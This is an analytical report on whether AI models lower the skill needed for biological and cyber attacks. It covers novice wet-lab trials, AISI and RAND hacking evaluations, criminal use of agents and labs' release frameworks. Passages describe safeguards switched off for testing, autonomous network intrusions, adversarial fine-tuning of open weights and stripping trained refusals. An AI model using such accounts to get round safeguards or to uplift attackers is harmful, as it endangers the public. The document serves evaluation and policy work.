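The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. These steps are far from independent, because if a few more people in one group start a task, that group is likely to lead at several later steps too. The pattern still suggests that AI helped novices get started and move further through a procedure, although it did not help more of them finish all the core work in eight weeks.

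### What the trial could have missed

The trial was too small for such low success rates. From pilot data, the researchers had predicted that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Having 75 people in each group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Success was actually so rare that, as Active Site acknowledges, one or two lucky participants could have changed the direction of the main result.

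The number of people needed can be worked out approximately. Let p₁ be the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it. For a one-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people. The two numbers in the first bracket come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Taking the observed 6.6% as p₁ gives the following sizes.

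| True success rate with AI | Increase over the internet group | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 1.5 times | About 860 |
| 13.2% | 2 times | About 250 |
| 19.8% | 3 times | About 80 |

With groups of 76 and 77 people, the trial had a good chance of detecting a tripling of the success rate but not a doubling. The exact test that Hong and colleagues used requires slightly larger groups than this formula suggests. They estimated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Finding no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect on whether people completed the core tasks.

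The trial is much stronger evidence that few novices with AI could complete the tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 13% for the group's true success rate. That range excludes both the 40% that the researchers planned for and the rate that most outside forecasters expected.

Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median prediction was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. Virologists, who predicted 30% and 40%, were less accurate than "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate forecasts), who predicted 8% and 16%. Virologists may underestimate how hard their work is for novices, though the survey included only 17 of them.

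After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, while 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked about an imaginary trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. The median estimate for that case was 0.7%, so the forecasters expected a fivefold increase in novices' success rate to roughly double the risk. That seems sensible, since an outbreak depends on much besides whether novices can complete these tasks.

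A government or a big company could afford a larger trial. This trial cost $1.9 million, according to Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, writing for METR, an organisation that tests AI models. At the same cost per person, a trial with 500 people would cost about $6 million. Righetti thinks people who can run such a trial well are scarcer than money, since setting up the first one took four of them more than a year.

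### Wrong advice from the models

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND looked again at why so few people with AI had succeeded at molecular cloning. They read the participants' conversations with the models and compared them with the participants' laboratory notebooks (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*).

Before any lab work, participants had to choose the right components and a suitable method, which they could do entirely on a computer. Many requested a mixture of right and wrong components, and then used the wrong ones. The original analysis had nonetheless recorded 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as choosing correctly. Since only 12 people in the AI group finished the task, this made it seem that nearly all the failures had happened during the lab work.

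Rodriguez and colleagues therefore looked at what people used in their last attempt. Thirty-three had used the right components, and 29 of those had also chosen a method that could work. The other 31 could not have succeeded, however skilled they were with their hands. Twelve of the 29 succeeded, or 41%, about twice the 21% calculated from the original count of 56.

The 41% probably overstates how well a typical novice would do. People who chose correctly may have been more able or careful, and so more likely to do the practical work well too. But even if all 60 had succeeded at that rate, about 25 people would have finished, or 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. That would be a clear but not transformative benefit on this task.

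Bad advice therefore explains part of the AI group's failure. It is less clear how much of the missing *uplift* it explains, because the internet group did about equally badly with no AI to mislead it. Most people in the internet group must have made other mistakes or run out of time. Practical difficulties also remained in the AI group, where 17 of the 29 people with a workable approach still failed.

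SecureBio's researchers had already argued that people exaggerate the barrier of tacit knowledge, and Mak was an author of both articles, which is a reason to check their reading of the notebooks. But the correction is persuasive, because failing with the wrong components isn't evidence of poor hands-on skill.

### No repeat with newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect a new trial to find more uplift, but nobody seems to have published a wet-lab trial of novices using 2026 models, so the only large measurement is more than a year old.

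Companies have meanwhile tested the models themselves. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks that test whether AI agents can interpret raw data from routine experiments. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes tests of whether OpenAI's newest models can predict experimental results, invent methods of analysis and carry out work in a simulated laboratory. Such tests can show that a model gives better answers than its predecessors, but not what a beginner would do with those answers. In 2025, there turned out to be a wide gap between the answers models gave and what beginners did with them.

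After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected little change. They predicted that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. They made these predictions before the reanalysis appeared, and may have thought the trial showed a limit on what novices can do by hand. If wrong advice caused many of the failures, 7% is probably too low.

Righetti, writing for METR, argues that researchers should run a trial about every six months and use the results to check the quicker tests that companies can do before each release. Four new frontier models came out while this trial was running. A repeat would be most useful if it kept the same tasks and gave one group the mid-2025 models. Otherwise, a higher success rate might only mean that the new participants were more capable or more used to AI.

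### Why AI helped so little

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Those who stress tacit knowledge can cite this as evidence, because watching somebody work conveys things that a written answer leaves out. The AI group also became less convinced between the second week and the eighth that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

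But the pattern across tasks doesn't fit this explanation well. Experts had expected cell culture to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and on judging the health of cells by eye, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher. More than four-fifths of each group failed at cloning, where much of the difficulty lay in choices made on a computer. These results support the view of Jia and colleagues that novices can pick up some manual skills in weeks. They don't show that novices can learn all manual skills that quickly, since virus production also had a low success rate.

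Another explanation is that the participants used the models poorly. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although the models might have spotted a problem in one. Zhang found that models often did better alone than with a novice, which also suggests that people don't use them effectively. However, Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how much people used AI and whether they succeeded at cell culture. Their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out, and people who were struggling may have used AI more.

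The effects of weak models are hard to separate from those of unskilled users. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* warns about beginners who can't recognise bad AI advice, and the cloning results fit that warning, since an expert might have rejected the advice. But users have less need to be able to catch mistakes when a model is right more often, so this obstacle could shrink without novices learning anything. Relying more on the models was associated with better results in Zhang's study, where the models usually outperformed the people, but it could have misled people in the cloning task.

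It is also unclear whether the trial's conditions made novices look more or less capable than they would be elsewhere. Someone outside the trial could ask other people for help, take longer than eight weeks and work through the night. But they would also have to find a laboratory and supplies, which the trial provided, and join separate steps into one project. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative* adds that turning a biological agent into a weapon involves later stages that need different skills. Even a large uplift on the core tasks would therefore help with only part of making a weapon.

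It is clear that wrong advice mattered in cloning and that people still had practical difficulty after choosing a workable approach. The evidence that poor prompting contributed is less direct. A trial could separate these explanations by giving one group a newer model, another group a newer model and longer training in using it, and a third group a human teacher.

### Whether experts gain more

All of these explanations assume that novices are the right people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. OpenAI's 2024 study also found larger gains for experts than for students, though the difference could have been due to chance.

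Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), which describes the company's tests of that model, reports a more recent trial with biologists who had doctorates. Their written plans scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone. The difference was statistically significant, but the graders considered no plan fully viable.

The experts gained more than novices in points but less in proportion. Their scores rose by 27 points, a 1.7-fold increase, while the scores of novices in Zhang's study rose by only about 12 points but more than tripled. The tasks and scoring differed, so neither comparison shows who benefits more from AI. For misuse, the final level of ability probably matters more than the gain, and experts start much closer to being able to complete the task.

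The Active Site data are of little use here. Hong and colleagues found no sign that participants with more biology experience gained more from AI in cell culture, but they had deliberately recruited people with very little experience. Nobody seems to have published a wet-lab trial of AI help for experts.

Experts would probably be the first to gain a dangerous ability from AI, since they need less help. If so, a policy that takes effect only when novices succeed in a trial would come late. Novices still matter because there are so many of them, so trials of both groups would be useful. A result for one group can't be assumed to apply to the other.

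Anthropic's report on misuse of its models in September 2026 describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons, according to Gounder (2026) in *Anthropic report*. None of the five involved a novice. When Claude refused one group's request, the group turned to another company's model.

The cases are not evidence of uplift, because nobody knows what the scientists would have achieved without AI. They may not be evidence of weapons work either. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that the same research can serve peaceful or defensive purposes, and that one can't tell from the report whether any of it was connected to a weapons programme. Some of the scientists hid their locations, but they may have done so to keep their work secret or just to use a good tool that was blocked in their country.

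Five cases from one company are also weak evidence of how many novices are trying. A specialist's request may be easier to recognise as dangerous than a beginner's vague question, and Anthropic can't see what people ask other companies' models or models they run on their own computers.

Trials with experts will be harder to run. Righetti notes at METR that experts are difficult to recruit, and that success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure. Experts also differ from one another far more than beginners do, so two small groups might be unequal from the start. Researchers could partly avoid this by giving each expert two harmless tasks of similar difficulty, one with AI and one without, and varying the order. Comparing each expert's two results would let researchers learn more from fewer people.

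## AI and the skill needed for hacking

In the biology trials, AI models could only give advice, and novices still had to do the laboratory work by hand. Hacking happens on computers, so an AI agent can both explain the work and do it. A malware kit does only what its author built it to do, and its buyer may be stuck if the attack fails for an unexpected reason. An agent can read the error message, change its approach and try again.

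Agents could therefore change how the skill needed for hacking declines. In the decline shown in the CERT chart, experts packaged one attack at a time, and each package became less useful as owners patched the flaw it exploited. An agent that could write a working attack for most published flaws would lower the skill needed for all those attacks at once. Patching one flaw would then do less to raise the required skill again, because the agent could look for another that the owner had missed.

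To find out whether AI is reducing the skill needed for hacking, we need to know what models can do alone, what novices achieve with them, and what criminals do with them. People often use evidence about one of these to answer a question about another.

### What models can do alone

Models have improved quickly at hacking tests. In early 2024 they completed just over 10% of the tasks that UK AISI rates as apprentice-level, and by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* they completed half. Like Kwa and colleagues, the institute estimates the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. Three months later it revised the figure to 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

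One of those newer models was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations in April 2026. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which distinguishes finding a flaw in software from exploiting a known one. The review combined about fifteen sets of test tasks, most of which measure exploitation. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

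Epoch AI is less sure how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantage in this work may be that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious.

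The jump in AI's ability to exploit flaws probably matters more for unskilled attackers than any gain in its ability to find them, since these attackers have usually relied on flaws that others had already found. Fewer false alarms could also help them, because telling a real flaw from an apparent one normally takes expertise.

The latest results come from simulated company networks. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended one. AISI then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into it without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs.

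| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

This is a large advance in a short time, but the test left out several obstacles. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so members of the public would not get the same help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network, and that a mistake in the network's setup gave the model a head start. Twelve successes out of twelve are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into Zero Energy reliably, with a 95% confidence interval for the success rate of about 74% to 100%. They are much weaker evidence of how many other networks it could enter, because all twelve runs were on the same one.

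Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, got more mixed results in another outside test. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but never succeeded against fully hardened ones. The model scored 52% for evading detection, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. Irregular evidently used a stricter standard for "hardened" than Zero Energy did. The evasion scores also suggest that a security team could have made a real difference, though Irregular did not test the models on Zero Energy.

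### What novices achieve with AI

Few controlled studies have measured what novices can do with AI in hacking. An early one took place in June 2023 and is described in *Hacking with AI* (2024) by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council. People with different amounts of experience played cyber war games using either ChatGPT or search engines and other online material. DFRLab combined the results with a review of published work and concluded that AI was most useful for social engineering (tricking people rather than computers), but that conclusion is now largely outdated.

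The largest trial is much more recent. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study that RAND ran for the British institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants included novices and people with technical backgrounds. Half could use leading AI models of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI. Everyone attempted practice challenges, including three complete chains of attack.

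AI made little clear difference. Almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI, and most of the estimated gains were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, though this difference could also have been due to chance.

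A real effect of AI could have missed significance, because splitting 157 people by both skill and access leaves small groups. For example, if 20% of 40 people succeeded without AI and 38% of another 40 succeeded with it, the difference would fall just short of significance at the usual 5% level in a two-sided test. The smaller gain among technical participants may also exaggerate how much more AI helps novices, since people who can already do the easiest chain have less room to improve.

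Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. They suggest that it gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than making every step easier. Model refusals also hindered people. Half of those with AI had a request refused, and 40% of that group needed at least three follow-ups.

A few months later, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the newer Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report that the agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The people in the trial had eight hours. The researchers gave the agent simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

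This is a striking reversal, but the title of their report claims more than the experiment showed, since no novices took part. The researchers already knew the challenges and could presumably tell when the agent had stopped making progress. One model also used progress that another had left on a target, so some of the times and costs may be too low. Even so, the instructions were simple enough that most people who can install the tool could probably have given them. Sperisen and colleagues point out that chatbots can also help people install it.

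The change from chatbot to agent may matter as much as the newer models. In the trial, a participant had to understand each suggestion, carry it out and describe the result to the chatbot. An agent does all of this itself, which removes the steps where novices were most likely to go wrong. The rerun used newer models and also switched from chatbots to agents, so it can't show how much each change contributed. RAND could separate the two by testing novices with the 2026 models both as chatbots and as agents.

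Tests of an AI model working alone are a better guide to what novices can do with its help in hacking than in biology, because a beginner using an AI agent to hack may only have to choose a goal and wait.

A company that runs an agent can still refuse requests or close accounts, much as a booter's operator can stop serving a customer. It can't do this with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In AISI's tests, the best open-weight model for hacking was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. It performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on short tasks and trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months overall. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. People can therefore probably get help close to what solved RAND's challenges without any company's permission.

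Competition results suggest that AI may help experienced hackers more than less skilled ones. In NeuroGrid, a three-day contest on the training platform Hack The Box, 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. The AI-assisted teams completed more of the 36 challenges, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. However, *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports large gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones.

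This seems to contradict the RAND trial, where novices gained more. However, NeuroGrid did not assign teams to use AI at random, so the novices who chose agents may have differed from those who didn't. Running an agent well probably also took skill at the time, and may take less as agents improve. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) can't settle which group gains more, because it describes only one student, an undergraduate with no hacking experience who learned with an AI agent. The agent made it easier to get started by providing an overview and a structure, but it also raised problems of trust and dependence.

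### What criminals do with AI

Criminals showed interest in AI well before there was much evidence that it helped them. CoinGeek describes a study of cybercrime forums that found many requests for free access to "Dark AI" products, which are chatbots advertised for crime. Forum members said very little about whether the products were useful, and one developer eventually admitted that a well-known service had been a marketing strategy. As with the Cambridge studies of booters, the most capable criminals may not have discussed their work on forums.

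AI companies have published more direct evidence. Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 described an extortion campaign in which a criminal used Claude Code to do much of the work. It also described a person who sold ransomware but apparently could not have built it without Claude. If so, AI enabled someone who would once have had to buy a malware kit to sell kits instead. The judgement that the seller depended on Claude was Anthropic's own, and nobody knows whether the seller would otherwise have hired a programmer or given up.

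A handful of such cases can't show how common they are, since each company sees only its own users. A company also chooses which cases to publish, and may prefer ones that make its models look powerful or its security team look vigilant. Companies are less likely to report on beginners who ask a model for help, fail and give up, because those cases are less interesting.

Government agencies see attacks regardless of which AI model the attackers used. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that many attackers were using agent software that security professionals had developed to test defences. They combined it with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The FBI had warned that criminals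 and state-sponsored groups were using one such program.

The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that the agents' tools gave attackers nothing they could not already get. The agents were faster, more thorough and cheap to run. This suggests that AI has so far mainly let each attacker make more attempts. It may also have enabled people to carry out attacks who could not do so before, but the NCSC's account doesn't show how skilled the attackers were.

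Three weeks earlier, British officials had said they had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both statements could be true. If a gang that used to make 100 attacks a month by hand now makes 60 by hand and 40 with an AI agent, AI-assisted attacks have risen from zero to 40 while the total has not changed. The NCSC gave no count for the "marked rise", so outsiders can't tell how much of it added to the total number of attacks.

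The agents' attacks are also easy to detect, so they may make up a larger share of the attacks that organisations notice than of all attacks. The NCSC warned that future agents might be harder to detect, in which case the number of reported attacks could fall while the total number rose.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, the programming language that about 70% of websites rely on, became an unusually public test of how quickly attackers can use a new discovery. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used AI models and reported them to PHP's developers. Word leaked before a fix was ready, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws first.

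Somebody tried to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the fix, according to Tsai (2026) in *PHP2Shell*. Amazon recorded the attempt on a network of decoy servers, which exist to attract and study attacks. The security company OffSeq first saw an attempt on its own decoys about 16 hours before the fix, as it reports in *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026). In 48 hours it recorded attempts from nine internet addresses.

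By 26 October, attackers had succeeded against deliberately vulnerable decoys, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no wave of attacks on real websites. None seems to have become public by early December either. On 3 December, Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), published on the technology site TechTarget, asked whether the security industry had overreacted.

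The PHP case shows that attackers can start before defenders have a fix, whereas in the 1990s cases that Arbaugh and colleagues studied, the patch came before the reported intrusions. But we can learn little from it about how soon unskilled people can use a new flaw, because nobody has established who made the early attempts, and someone with access to leaked details may well have been an expert. OffSeq found signs of a named tool, so somebody had apparently begun to package the attack within two days. OffSeq's decoys could record attempts but could not show whether the tool worked.

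Several things may explain why mass attacks did not follow. PHP's developers announced in advance when the fix would arrive, and some websites went offline until they could install it. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes worldwide patching. The flaws may also have been difficult to exploit reliably on ordinary servers, in which case the alarm was excessive. But if fast patching prevented the attacks, the alarm was the reason people patched so quickly.

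Data on attacks against servers that remained unpatched would help distinguish these explanations. Fast patching can't protect those servers, so if attackers mostly left them alone too, the flaws were probably hard to use or attackers had easier targets. A survey of these servers would also have to look for quiet intrusions, which owners may not discover for months.

It is also too early to be sure the danger has passed. In one of the 1990s cases, reports of intrusions began to rise six months after disclosure. The Log4j attacks of 2021, however, began within hours of disclosure, without the help of AI agents. How easy a flaw is to exploit, and how many computers have it, may still affect the speed of attacks more than AI does.

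### Whether defenders gain as much

The PHP case also shows how AI can help defenders. The audits found flaws affecting versions of PHP going back to 2012, so human reviewers had apparently missed them for some 14 years. PHP's developers could then repair them for everybody. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated searching could eventually favour defenders in this situation.

Other software makers are repairing flaws at record rates. In November, the head of the NCSC said that the developers of Linux, which runs most web servers, had patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. Nobody knows how many flaws remain, so it is unclear from these numbers whether defenders are getting ahead.

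AI can also help less skilled people defend a network. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri, 2025) tested 58 people on recognising fraudulent emails or signs of an intrusion. With AI, they wrongly flagged fewer genuine emails and missed fewer intrusions. The study was small, but it suggests that AI can reduce the skill needed for defence as well as attack.

Defenders may still benefit more slowly than attackers. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker can let an agent make thousands of attempts and ignore the failures, but a company that lets an agent change its network risks shutting down its own business. Chismon expects the imbalance to last at least in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

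A fix also protects only those who install it. Phones and web browsers largely update themselves, so their users need hardly any skill. A hospital or factory may have to test each update with old software it depends on, and an AI agent can look for the flaw that the update fixes during those tests.

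## Deciding whether and how to release an AI model

Defenders need time to install fixes before attackers can use a new capability, and AI companies have some control over how much time defenders get. A company can keep a new model for its own staff, offer it to selected organisations, sell access with safeguards, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have written rules for this choice. In biology, Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules depend on how much skill a person would still need with the model's help.

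### Whom the biology rules name

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for models that could significantly help people "with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" to produce and use chemical or biological weapons. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level if it gives meaningful help to a novice, defined as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers to "low to medium resourced actors" without mentioning their training.

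| Company | Who gets the help | What help counts | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds | Significant help with weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Filter requests and answers, control who is exempt from the filters, and protect the weights from theft |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant background | Meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Have strong safeguards against misuse before release, and protect the weights during development |
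| Google | Actors with low to medium resources | Help that adds expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI | Show that the remaining risk is acceptable before public release |

These definitions cover different people. An engineering graduate has a basic technical background, but perhaps not one relevant to biology. A wealthy group with no scientists might meet none of the three definitions, although it could hire people with the skill.

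These people also differ somewhat from the novices in the laboratory trials. Active Site recruited people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, while a biology graduate may have spent a year doing laboratory work. A model could therefore meet Anthropic's or OpenAI's threshold even if a trial with Active Site's participants found no uplift.

The thresholds also don't specify a success rate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that OpenAI's wording could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. In a country where a million people have the relevant background, that could be 100 people or a million. Google partly avoids this problem by referring to expected harm, which depends on how many people succeed and how much damage they do. But to calculate expected harm, Google would need to know how many people would try,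 and nobody knows that number.

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, summarised in ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, gives the reason for naming people with basic training. Such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to do this kind of damage, and Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate. These are two premises of the general argument that easier misuse leads to more harm. The premise about defences is more plausible for biology than for software, because the human body can't be patched overnight the way software can.

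Anthropic and OpenAI have separate thresholds for models that help experts. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold if it can replace a rare specialist, one of perhaps only hundreds in the world, and so enable a well-funded team to develop a new kind of weapon. Such a team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, for example. The threshold addresses the worry that experts will gain a dangerous ability before novices do. It would be hard to test, because there are few such specialists to compare the model with.

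Under OpenAI's thresholds for hacking, a model reaches "High" if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, and "Critical" if it can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Neither threshold mentions novices, which makes sense because a user needs to know little when an AI agent does the whole job.

### Decisions before the evidence was in

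In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models, under a standard it calls ASL-3. Anthropic had not established that the model needed them. Its policy required the stronger standard if a model reached the capability threshold, or if the company could not yet show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under the ordinary standard.

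The new safeguards included filters that checked requests and answers for help with long, complete weapons projects. The filters did not try to block single facts that anyone could look up. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, including a limit on how fast data could leave the company's systems. The weights are a very large file, so this limit would slow down a thief trying to copy them.

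OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on the web. In the *ChatGPT agent system card*, OpenAI classified the agent as "High" in biology, though it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that one staff member said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without comprehensive safeguards. The safeguards included refusals and a system that flagged suspicious requests for experts to review. OpenAI later gave GPT-5 the same classification for the same reason.

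*Risky Business*, a report by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI's caution as a model for other developers. Such caution can be worth the cost even when harm is unlikely. Suppose safeguards cost $50 million a year, including the value of the legitimate work they block, and an outbreak would cost $100 billion. The safeguards pay for themselves if they reduce the yearly chance of an outbreak by more than 1 in 2,000.

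Active Site's trial later found that very few novices could finish the core laboratory tasks with the leading models of that summer, even with the filters off. The safeguards may have come earlier than necessary, at least against novices. But nobody had those results in May or July, and Anthropic also wanted to develop and test its safeguards before it needed them.

A company that treats every new model as if it had crossed the threshold, as a precaution, has less reason to pay for a trial to find out whether any of them has. The label then shows which safeguards apply but little about how much the model helps novices. A reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a critical post, asked how a model that reaches the threshold differs from one that the company only treats as if it had. Users of Claude Opus 4 would have seen no difference, but Anthropic kept the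 right to relax the safeguards if later tests showed that the model had not reached the threshold.

Google says it has not had to make this choice. Helen King, a vice president at Google DeepMind, told Axios in July 2026 that no model had reached Google's critical level, and that Google would not launch one that did without appropriate protections (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026). Google's framework differs from its rivals' frameworks, so this does not show that its models give novices less help than theirs do.

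### Restricted first, public later

Anthropic's next big advance in hacking ability was Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations in April 2026 so that they could secure their software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Defenders therefore had about two months to use such a model before the public could, and longer if the safeguards held.

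OpenAI faced a harder case that summer with its Astra model. According to *Path to Astra*, the company decided on 7 August that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, and by 1 September it had concluded that the model met that threshold. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Some work on Astra went ahead under stricter security. Outsiders can't easily judge whether this counts as a halt, because OpenAI decides when its own safeguards are adequate. OpenAI also announced it would revise the framework.

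Companies can rewrite these rules because they are largely voluntary. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic still promises at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, regardless of what others do.

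Some biosecurity experts want governments to make some of the decisions about releasing AI models. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, says the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful American models for national security risks. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) also describes a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI already adds meaningfully to the risk of biological weapons or will within two to three years. They saw the main danger as AI helping less skilled people and states. The survey measures expert opinion, and biosecurity experts have overestimated what novices can do before.

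### Why published weights are different

A company that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw the model later, because people keep their copies, which they can also alter. According to Google's framework, releasing weights may let people remove any safeguards the developer trained into the model or placed around it. A developer therefore has to judge an open model by what it could do after someone has tried to misuse it with better tools than exist on the day of release.

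Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its staff trained a copy of the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes the work. The altered model still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High". In biology, it scored slightly higher than the open models already available. OpenAI took these results as support for publishing the weights.

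This is a sensible test, but it can only show what one team achieved in the time it had, and later users can take as long as they like. OpenAI's own framework treats any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people may eventually get from it.

Some protections are harder to remove than others. A model that has learned dangerous material but been trained to refuse may need only a little more training to stop refusing, whereas a model that never saw the material would have to learn it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) reports that when selected biology texts were left out of a model's training data, the gap in its knowledge persisted through a large amount of further training on such texts. But the model could still use the information if someone included it in a prompt. Filtering training data may therefore hinder novices, who don't know what to include,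 more than experts.

### How long a restriction lasts

Keeping one model closed delays wide access to a capability only until an open model can match it. AISI estimated in mid-2026 that this took four to seven months for hacking. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models were on average about three months behind closed ones across a broad set of tests. Both estimates can be right, because a model can catch up faster on common tests than on long attacks.

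Neither figure provides much information about biology. Both could also change quickly, because several companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, publish the weights of large models.

If the four-to-seven-month lag applied to Claude Mythos Preview, an open model would have matched it between August and November 2026. The lag is an average, though, and an unusually large advance may take longer to copy.

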